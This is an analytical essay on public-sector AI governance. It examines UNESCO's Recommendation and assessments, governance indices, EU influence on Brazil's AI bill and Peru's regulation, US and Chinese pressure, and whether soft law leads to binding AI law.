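An official who fills in UNESCO's assessment depends on the supplier for many of the answers. A study of 2,972 companies in 11 sectors and five regions gives some idea of what to expect from suppliers. UNESCO and the Thomson Reuters Foundation published it in March 2026, according to Media Rights Agenda's *UNESCO, Thomson Reuters Foundation Publish New Report Highlighting Gaps in AI Governance*. The study used public disclosures and companies' answers to a survey.

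Digital Watch's *Corporate AI governance gaps highlighted in UNESCO report* reports that nearly 44 percent of the companies said publicly that they had an AI strategy or guidelines, but only 13 percent claimed to follow a formal governance framework. Just over 12 percent reported a policy to ensure that a human oversees AI systems, and 72 percent reported no AI-related impact assessment.

These companies operate around the world, and most of them probably use AI rather than supply it, so the figures do not describe how software suppliers behave in Africa, Latin America or South Asia. A company may also carry out assessments without publishing them, but these are of little use to a buyer unless the contract includes a right to see them. A ministry in a large market may get that right by asking, while Marovia's may have to accept the standard terms.

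### What the measures miss

The company study and the index rely heavily on published documents. This favours organisations that publish a lot, and it can hide good practice as well as bad. An official in Nepal who refuses to buy a dubious system may leave no public record. An unused ethics portal counts as evidence, and Marovia's ethics commission might count as implementation because it exists, although it has met twice and has no budget line.

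The Global Index's method therefore works best for showing whether a government has followed up on a policy text in some way, which is roughly the step from the second level of adoption to the fourth. It is much less useful for the fifth level, because a researcher can more easily find out whether a government has an oversight body than whether that body has ever made a ministry change a formula.

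The index relies on one local expert in each country, who is part of a network of more than 150 researchers (Global Center on AI Governance, *Annual Report 2025/2026*, 2026). Local experts know the language and the politics, and they can find a decree that a researcher searching from abroad would miss. But the result may depend on that expert's diligence and contacts. In a small country, the expert may hope to work for the ministry next year and so may be reluctant to criticize it. Where the government arrests its critics, reporting its misuse of AI could be dangerous, so the true number of countries with misuse is probably higher than 35.

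Britain and Canada fund the index. The Center has worked for UNESCO on readiness assessments and with Google and Meta on other projects, including a white paper on cloud policy with Google. These ties don't show that anyone influenced the scores, and the low average of 27 for the Global South doesn't reflect well on UNESCO's work there. But the index's indicators are partly based on the Recommendation, so a government can raise its score by adopting what UNESCO recommends, whether or not people benefit.

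The evidence also ends in September 2025, before India published its guidelines, South Africa withdrew its draft and Bangladesh launched its readiness assessment. The World Bank's survey is more recent and includes informal use, but it depends on what officials know and choose to report, and a central digital agency can't count the chatbots that staff use on their own phones.

For Oxford Insights' latest Government AI Readiness Index, Iida, Rahim and colleagues (2025) scored 195 countries separately on governance and on public bodies' adoption of AI. They concluded that AI was moving "from strategy to reality", though some of their examples are announcements, such as the launch of Nigeria's AI Scaling Hub. Adoption in this index means using AI more, so a government that automated welfare decisions without safeguards might score well on adoption and badly on governance. Its overall rank alone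 would not show this.

### Which barriers are political?

Officials in the World Bank's survey named poor or missing data among the most common obstacles in countries at every income level. In low-income economies, 58 percent of governments also named a lack of AI policies or guidelines. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence identifies other obstacles in its *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building* of November 2026. Many systems work much worse in languages with little digital text, and in some of these languages users can get around safety protections more easily.

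Money and training can remove many of these obstacles. A donor could pay native speakers to write test questions in Wolof or Nepali, which a ministry could use to check whether a chatbot gives safe answers before buying it. Cleaning up a welfare database takes longer, but it would prevent some false matches. Iida and colleagues found that many governments still lack dedicated funding for AI.

However, the World Bank's respondents described obstacles to using AI. If donors remove these obstacles, governments will use more AI, but whether they use it more carefully depends on other decisions. Some of those decisions require little work. A ministry could take a week to write a two-page rule on what staff may paste into a chatbot, although getting everyone to follow it would take longer. Yet the World Bank reports that guidelines for generative AI are rare in low- and lower-middle-income countries.

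Disclosure also takes fairly little effort. A government has to do some work to find out which systems it uses. Indice Latam's *Ethical Algorithms* reports that the people preparing a guide to algorithmic transparency in Chile surveyed more than 800 public organisations. Once a government knows which systems it uses, listing them on a website would be a good start. Campaigners can help with the format, and a civil society network launched at UNESCO's 2025 forum in Thailand has drafted one, the *AI in Public Sector Transparency Tool* (2026).

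Far more countries have frameworks on AI transparency than require their own public bodies to disclose the AI systems they use, and cost is unlikely to be the main reason for this gap. A public list of these systems lets journalists ask who chose a supplier and lets people challenge decisions. Governments sometimes have good reason for secrecy, such as when criminals could use details of a fraud detection system to avoid it. But a ministry could withhold those details and still disclose that the system exists.

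Stopping a system is even more political. Telangana's government wanted to remove people from the ration rolls, and every wrongly cancelled card saved it money. Better-trained officials might have noticed the false matches sooner, but they would still have had to tell their superiors that the state should restore the cards and pay for the food. It is reasonable to expect such a report from assessors only if they have secure jobs, or a court or parliament to appeal to.

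If a government says it cannot afford to assess its police cameras, a donor could test whether money is the only barrier by offering to fund an independent assessment on condition that the results are published. A government that was only short of money would have good reason to accept.

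## Was the guidance the cause, or were foreign laws, markets and great powers?

A government that requires AI impact assessments is acting in line with the Recommendation, but it may have other reasons for doing so. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, seven months before the UNESCO vote. Large trading partners and technology suppliers also wanted things from governments in those years. If several of these influences favoured the same rules, the law would look much the same whichever of them mattered.

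### Why a simple comparison can mislead

Suppose a researcher compares 40 countries (the figures are invented). Thirteen of the 20 that had a UNESCO readiness assessment published an AI strategy within two years, compared with only seven of the other 20. UNESCO could truthfully report that assessed countries were nearly twice as likely to publish a strategy.

But suppose also that half of the 40 governments were already planning a strategy, and that most of these asked for an assessment because they wanted help with the strategy.

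| Invented figures | Assessed | Not assessed |
|---|---|---|
| Already planning a strategy | 12 of 16 published (75%) | 3 of 4 published (75%) |
| Not planning one | 1 of 4 published (25%) | 4 of 16 published (25%) |
| All countries | 13 of 20 published (65%) | 7 of 20 published (35%) |

Three quarters of governments with a plan published a strategy, compared with one quarter of those without a plan. Within each group, the rate was the same whether or not UNESCO had assessed the government. The gap of 30 percentage points between assessed and unassessed governments is entirely due to selection bias, because governments with a plan were more likely to ask for an assessment.

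The bias can also make the guidance look less effective than it is. UNESCO sometimes chooses countries itself, and Japan's grants directed assessments to Africa and small island states, where many ministries are short of staff. If those countries would otherwise have published very little, a simple comparison would hide a real benefit. Grouping countries by their earlier plans doesn't always solve the problem, because a UNESCO workshop may have given a minister the idea for the plan.

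The Recommendation itself is even harder to study because nearly every government accepted it on the same day, so there is no group of countries without it to compare them with.

### What would be better evidence?

Comparing successive drafts of a policy would help show whether UNESCO's guidance influenced it. Cambodia's ministry was on its second draft when UNESCO's report came out, so a researcher who had all the drafts could see which clauses appeared afterwards. The most useful clauses would be ones that UNESCO recommends and other models lack. For example, paragraph 88 of the Recommendation asks for dedicated public funds for women and girls, and the EU's AI Act has no equivalent. If a ministry added such a budget line a month after a UNESCO workshop, the EU would be an unlikely source. A new sentence on transparency would show very little, because other models also call for transparency.

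Officials can say which texts they had in front of them and who objected to what. But they may praise an adviser whose organisation might fund them again, and ministers like to present ideas as their own. A researcher should also talk to the junior staff who wrote the drafts and to the finance ministry, which has less reason to praise UNESCO.

Researchers could also match each assessed country with an unassessed one that had similar income, staffing and earlier plans. The two might still differ in something nobody recorded, such as an unusually energetic minister. When more governments ask for an assessment than a grant can cover, UNESCO could run a fairer test. It could draw lots to decide which countries go first, then compare them with those still waiting.

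### How European rules reach other countries

The EU's AI Act is the main rival explanation. Anu Bradford, a legal scholar at Columbia University, coined the term "Brussels Effect" for the influence of EU rules abroad. *Taxonomy to Regulation* (2024) identifies the best-known example as the EU's data protection law, which many international companies apply worldwide although no government outside the EU requires them to.

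Companies can therefore spread EU rules without any new law at home, and governments can spread them by passing similar laws. *EU Digital Regulation and Guatemala* (2025) describes how compliance by companies could lead to such laws. Guatemalan companies that met EU standards to sell in Europe would probably lobby their government to impose the same standards on competitors.

*The EU AI Act Beyond Europe* (Okoro and Radeljić, 2026) examines how the Act might affect companies in South Africa, Nigeria, Kenya and Egypt. The Act could apply directly, for instance if a company in Lagos calculated a credit score that a European lender relied on. More often, a European customer might require audits and incident reports in a contract, or prefer a supplier that could show its test results. The paper uses legal texts and business scenarios to identify ways the Act could affect these companies, and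 does not measure how often it does.

All of this depends on doing business with Europe. The system that cancelled ration cards in Telangana served only the state government, so no European customer had a reason to ask how it was tested. Demand from European customers can therefore explain little of what governments do with their own systems, although a parliament might still copy the EU's law.

Even among companies, the effect may be weaker for AI than it was for privacy. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) summarises the argument. Companies rebuilt their data systems to comply with EU privacy law, and then had no reason to keep a weaker version for other markets. With AI, a company can sell the same model everywhere and change only the paperwork, giving European buyers a full risk assessment and other buyers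 the minimum. Marovia's ministry might then get the same software as a French ministry, but without the file that explains how it scores people.

The opposing argument is that companies that have signed the EU's code of practice may apply it worldwide to their most capable models. The code calls for safety measures built into the model itself, and making a different model for each market would be expensive.

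The EU has meanwhile postponed part of its own law through amendments that its member states gave final approval in June 2026, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). Rules for high-risk systems in fields such as employment and credit now start in December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products in August 2028, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). Okoro and Radeljić treat many of the high-risk rules as already in force, so their Lagos company has more time than they suggest.

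### Brazil's bill

Brazil's AI bill is a good test of the Brussels Effect because it is long and detailed enough for readers to identify its sources. A committee of jurists spent a year on the first version, which reached the Senate in May 2023. Zanatta and Rielli (2024), in *The Artificial Intelligence Legislation in Brazil*, describe the text that a Senate committee approved in December 2024. Their organisation, Data Privacy Brasil, contributed to the jurists' draft and campaigned for the bill.

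| Provision | UNESCO's Recommendation | EU AI Act | Brazil's bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social scoring | Rejects it without exceptions | Bans unjustified or disproportionate forms, for public bodies and companies | Bans "illegitimate or disproportionate" forms, for public bodies only |
| Surveillance | Rejects mass surveillance | Lets police use live biometric identification in public only in listed cases | Allows live biometric identification in public only in listed cases |
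| Levels of risk | Sets no fixed levels | Bans some uses and regulates high-risk ones | Bans some uses and regulates high-risk ones |
| Impact assessment | Asks for a regulation, especially for public authorities | Public bodies and some companies must assess high-risk systems they use | Companies and public bodies must assess high-risk systems and publish the conclusions |
| Decisions about people | Reasons, and a member of staff who can correct mistakes | An explanation of some high-risk decisions | An explanation, a right to challenge and human review for high-risk systems |
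| Works used in training | No rule on payment | A summary of the training data and respect for opt-outs | A summary, a right to refuse, and payment |
| Enforcement | None | National authorities and a central AI Office | Existing regulators, coordinated by the data protection authority |

The structure of Brazil's bill is European. Its wording on social scoring is particularly close to that of the European Commission's 2021 proposal, which also covered only public authorities and only unjustified or disproportionate treatment. UNESCO's sentence on social scoring has neither limit. The EU later extended its ban to companies, but Brazil's senators did not. The bill's definition of an AI system comes almost entirely from the OECD.

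Brazil's drafters also changed much of what they borrowed. *Bridging the Global Divide in AI Regulation* (2023) points out that the original bill, unlike the EU's, set duties and rights for all AI systems. The right to human review resembles UNESCO's principle of transparency, but Brazil's 2018 data protection law already lets people ask for a review of automated decisions, so the drafters had a domestic source for it.

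Brazilian interest groups account for much of the rest. In 2024 the senators dropped the single central regulator and relied on existing agencies, which mattered to many businesses. The confederation of industry got protections against mass layoffs removed. Musicians and actors campaigned to be paid when companies train AI on their work. They won a rule that The Rio Times' *Brazil A.I. Copyright Law Could Deter Investment, Critics Warn* describes as stricter than those of the EU, Japan or the United States. The technology industry warns that companies will train their models abroad instead.

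UNESCO's Recommendation may have helped supporters of Brazil's bill argue that its aims had international backing. But without the Recommendation, the EU's proposal and Brazil's own politics could still have led to nearly the same text.

The bill is still not law. The Senate passed it unanimously on 10 December 2024. The lower house planned to vote on 27 May 2026 but did not, because of political deadlock, disagreement over sensitive provisions and the election calendar, according to TozziniFreire's *Without A Legal Framework, ANPD And Sectoral Regulators Advance AI Regulation* (2026). The government also had to send a second bill to create the regulatory system, because Brazil's constitution allows only the executive to propose new administrative structures, as Barbieri Advogados' *Brazil’s AI Act* explains. Digital Policy Alert's *Brazil* dates that second bill to 8 December 2025.

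Congress then postponed the vote until after the October elections, according to Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026). Senado Notícias' *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026) reports that the bill was still in the lower house on 1 October, with 37 other proposals attached to it. If the lower house makes significant changes, the Senate must vote again.

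### Peru's law and regulation

Peru moved faster. In July 2023 its Congress passed a short law to promote AI for economic and social development. The law lists six principles, including privacy, ethical development and risk-based security standards, and puts the prime minister's office in charge, but it imposes few duties. The EU had not yet agreed on its AI Act, so Peru's legislators could have drawn only on the proposal.

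A government regulation of September 2025 set out the details and took effect in January 2026. The EU had already passed its AI Act by then, and the regulation follows the Act's general approach of prohibiting some uses and attaching duties, such as transparency and human oversight, to high-risk ones. The duties start at different times in different sectors. Unlike the Act, the regulation has no system of fines of its own.

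One of Peru's prohibitions is closer to UNESCO's text. It bans mass surveillance that lacks a legal basis or has a disproportionate effect on people's rights. The EU's Act has no general ban on mass surveillance. A government could get around Peru's first condition by passing a law that authorises the surveillance. This clause is the best sign of UNESCO's influence in the regulation, though campaigners and constitutional lawyers could have asked for the same thing.

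Peru has reached the third level of adoption, while Brazil's much more demanding bill has not. A law that promotes AI meets less opposition than one that regulates it, and Peru's ministers could add the prohibitions later without another vote in Congress. But a future government could also weaken them by decree. Schwab and colleagues found no requirement in Peru to test general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, or to report serious incidents that they cause.

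Schwab and colleagues mapped such rules in 20 places, including Brazil, Chile, India, Kenya, Nigeria, Peru and South Africa as well as richer countries. Only 22 percent of the provisions were binding by the end of July 2026. Brazil, Chile, Kenya and Nigeria had bills that would require companies that supply AI to assess risks, but none had passed. The EU has therefore influenced what these legislators draft more than what they enact. Its model, like UNESCO's, has so far reached only the second level in most of these countries.

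### Do European rules suit countries with weak enforcement?

Okolo and Raji report concerns that EU rules assume social norms, economies and enforcement capacity different from those elsewhere. Okoro and Radeljić add that official guidance on the EU AI Act often assumes a company already has a list of its AI systems and specialist lawyers to classify them. A small lender using software that its parent company chose may have neither, and the supplier may refuse to hand over the technical file.

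The EU's difficulties support the critics. In 2023 it asked the European standards bodies for technical standards on how companies can comply with the high-risk rules. The bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and only one standard had appeared by October 2026. If Marovia copied these rules, its five officials who can read a technical file would have to apply requirements that the European bodies have not finished defining.

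Zanatta and Rielli reply that a law made up of principles, which much of Brazil's private sector wanted in 2021 and 2022, would have been worse. They argue that it would have been ineffective without specific rules for the most dangerous uses. The rules can be lighter for small companies, and existing regulators can enforce them. Okoro and Radeljić similarly found that data protection, financial and cybersecurity laws in their four countries already offer a foundation, although responsibility is scattered.

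Both sides have a point, because some European rules are much easier to enforce than others. Enforcing a ban on live face recognition without a judge's permission requires a court and somebody willing to sue, and the Katiba Institute has shown that Kenya has both. Certifying medical software requires engineers and laboratories. A government with few specialists could adopt the bans now and add certification once it can hire the engineers.

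### Pressure from the United States and offers from China

The American government is pushing the other way. In November 2026 Bloomberg reported that President Donald Trump had told foreign leaders "we oppose any form of robust regulation" of AI. In August 2025 he had threatened tariffs on countries whose digital taxes and rules he considered unfair to American technology companies. Such threats can work, as when Canada dropped its tax on digital services in June 2025 after Trump broke off trade talks over it.

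But American pressure can explain only why governments abandon or delay AI rules, not why so many drafted them in the first place. TozziniFreire gives only domestic reasons for Brazil's delay, and Chile's science minister seems to have taken the United States as a model by choice.

China mostly acts through what it offers other countries. *The Differentiated Global South* (Cai and Guan, 2026) lists its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, the Digital Silk Road (its programme of digital infrastructure abroad) and AI models that anyone can download. Cai and Guan work at Fudan University in Shanghai and wrote for a forum at a Chinese AI conference, so they may be inclined to see these offers favourably. The offers could affect practice without changing any policy text. For example, a city that buys a Chinese or American camera network gains new means of surveillance, whatever the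 national strategy promises.

Cai and Guan describe developing countries as having "limited but meaningful agency". Bangladesh, which drew on Chinese, European and UNESCO initiatives at once, fits that description. They also think that small island states and other governments with little capacity depend heavily on templates from UNESCO or regional organisations. If so, UNESCO's wording has the most influence on governments that would struggle to carry it out.

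### Dependence on foreign suppliers

Technology companies can influence a government without making demands. Africa has 18 percent of the world's people and less than 1 percent of its data centre capacity, according to the website Developments Today, which summarised reporting by Rest of World. Since January 2025, Nigeria, Egypt and Kenya have released AI policies that describe dependence on large American firms as a strategic weakness. These countries also compete with one another for investment from the same firms.

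Microsoft and the Emirati company G42 planned a $1 billion data centre in Kenya, but the project stalled after the government hesitated to commit to buying as much computing as the companies wanted. A ministry that hopes to revive such a project has a reason to avoid imposing new duties on Microsoft.

This might help to explain why, as Schwab and colleagues found, no company that supplies general-purpose AI had a binding duty to report serious incidents outside the EU. Governments applied their rules to organisations they already supervised, such as banks, courts and online platforms. But Canada and Britain have the same gap, so poverty and a shortage of data centres cannot be the only causes.

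Rachel Adams, who founded the Global Center on AI Governance, argues that governments can gain more control without owning the whole technology. She suggests better purchasing rules, stronger control over sensitive data and clearer accountability for foreign suppliers. UNESCO recommends similar measures, so a minister who adopted them might be following its Recommendation or might only be reacting to a bad contract.

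### Does soft law lead to binding law or replace it?

Even if the guidance seldom causes a law directly, it could make one easier to pass by settling the vocabulary and getting officials used to the idea. Or it could give a government something to cite instead of passing a law.

One case for the first view comes from Brazil's telecoms regulator, Anatel. In April 2025 it issued a binding regulation with eight AI principles, including fairness, non-discrimination, privacy, and transparency and explainability. Telecoms companies must now follow them when they use AI for customer service or to detect fraud. Similar principles had appeared in OECD and UNESCO texts for years, and Anatel acted while the general AI bill was stalled in Congress. TozziniFreire does not say where Anatel got its list, so a link to either text is only plausible. Some of the principles are also still vague. For example,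 it is not obvious what "pluralism" requires of software that manages network traffic.

India's experience supports the second explanation, that foreign laws, markets and great powers were the cause. For almost a year, India openly relied on voluntary guidelines instead of a general law. Schwab and colleagues place it among the countries that publish methods for testing AI without requiring anyone to use them. When the electronics minister came to support a law in October 2026, he did not argue that the voluntary approach had prepared companies for it.

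Nobody can know whether India would have legislated sooner without its guidelines or had no general AI policy at all. The clearest difference between the two cases is that Anatel already had legal power over the companies it addressed. India's guidelines were addressed to everyone, and the committee that wrote them could not give orders.

If soft law usually led to binding law, legislators should be reusing its more careful wording. Schwab and colleagues found little sign of this for general-purpose AI. Nearly half of the non-binding texts they studied define the technology, while 15 of the 20 binding ones regulate it without defining it. Many of these texts are only a year or two old, though, and India's promised law will be an early test of how much of the guidelines its drafters keep.
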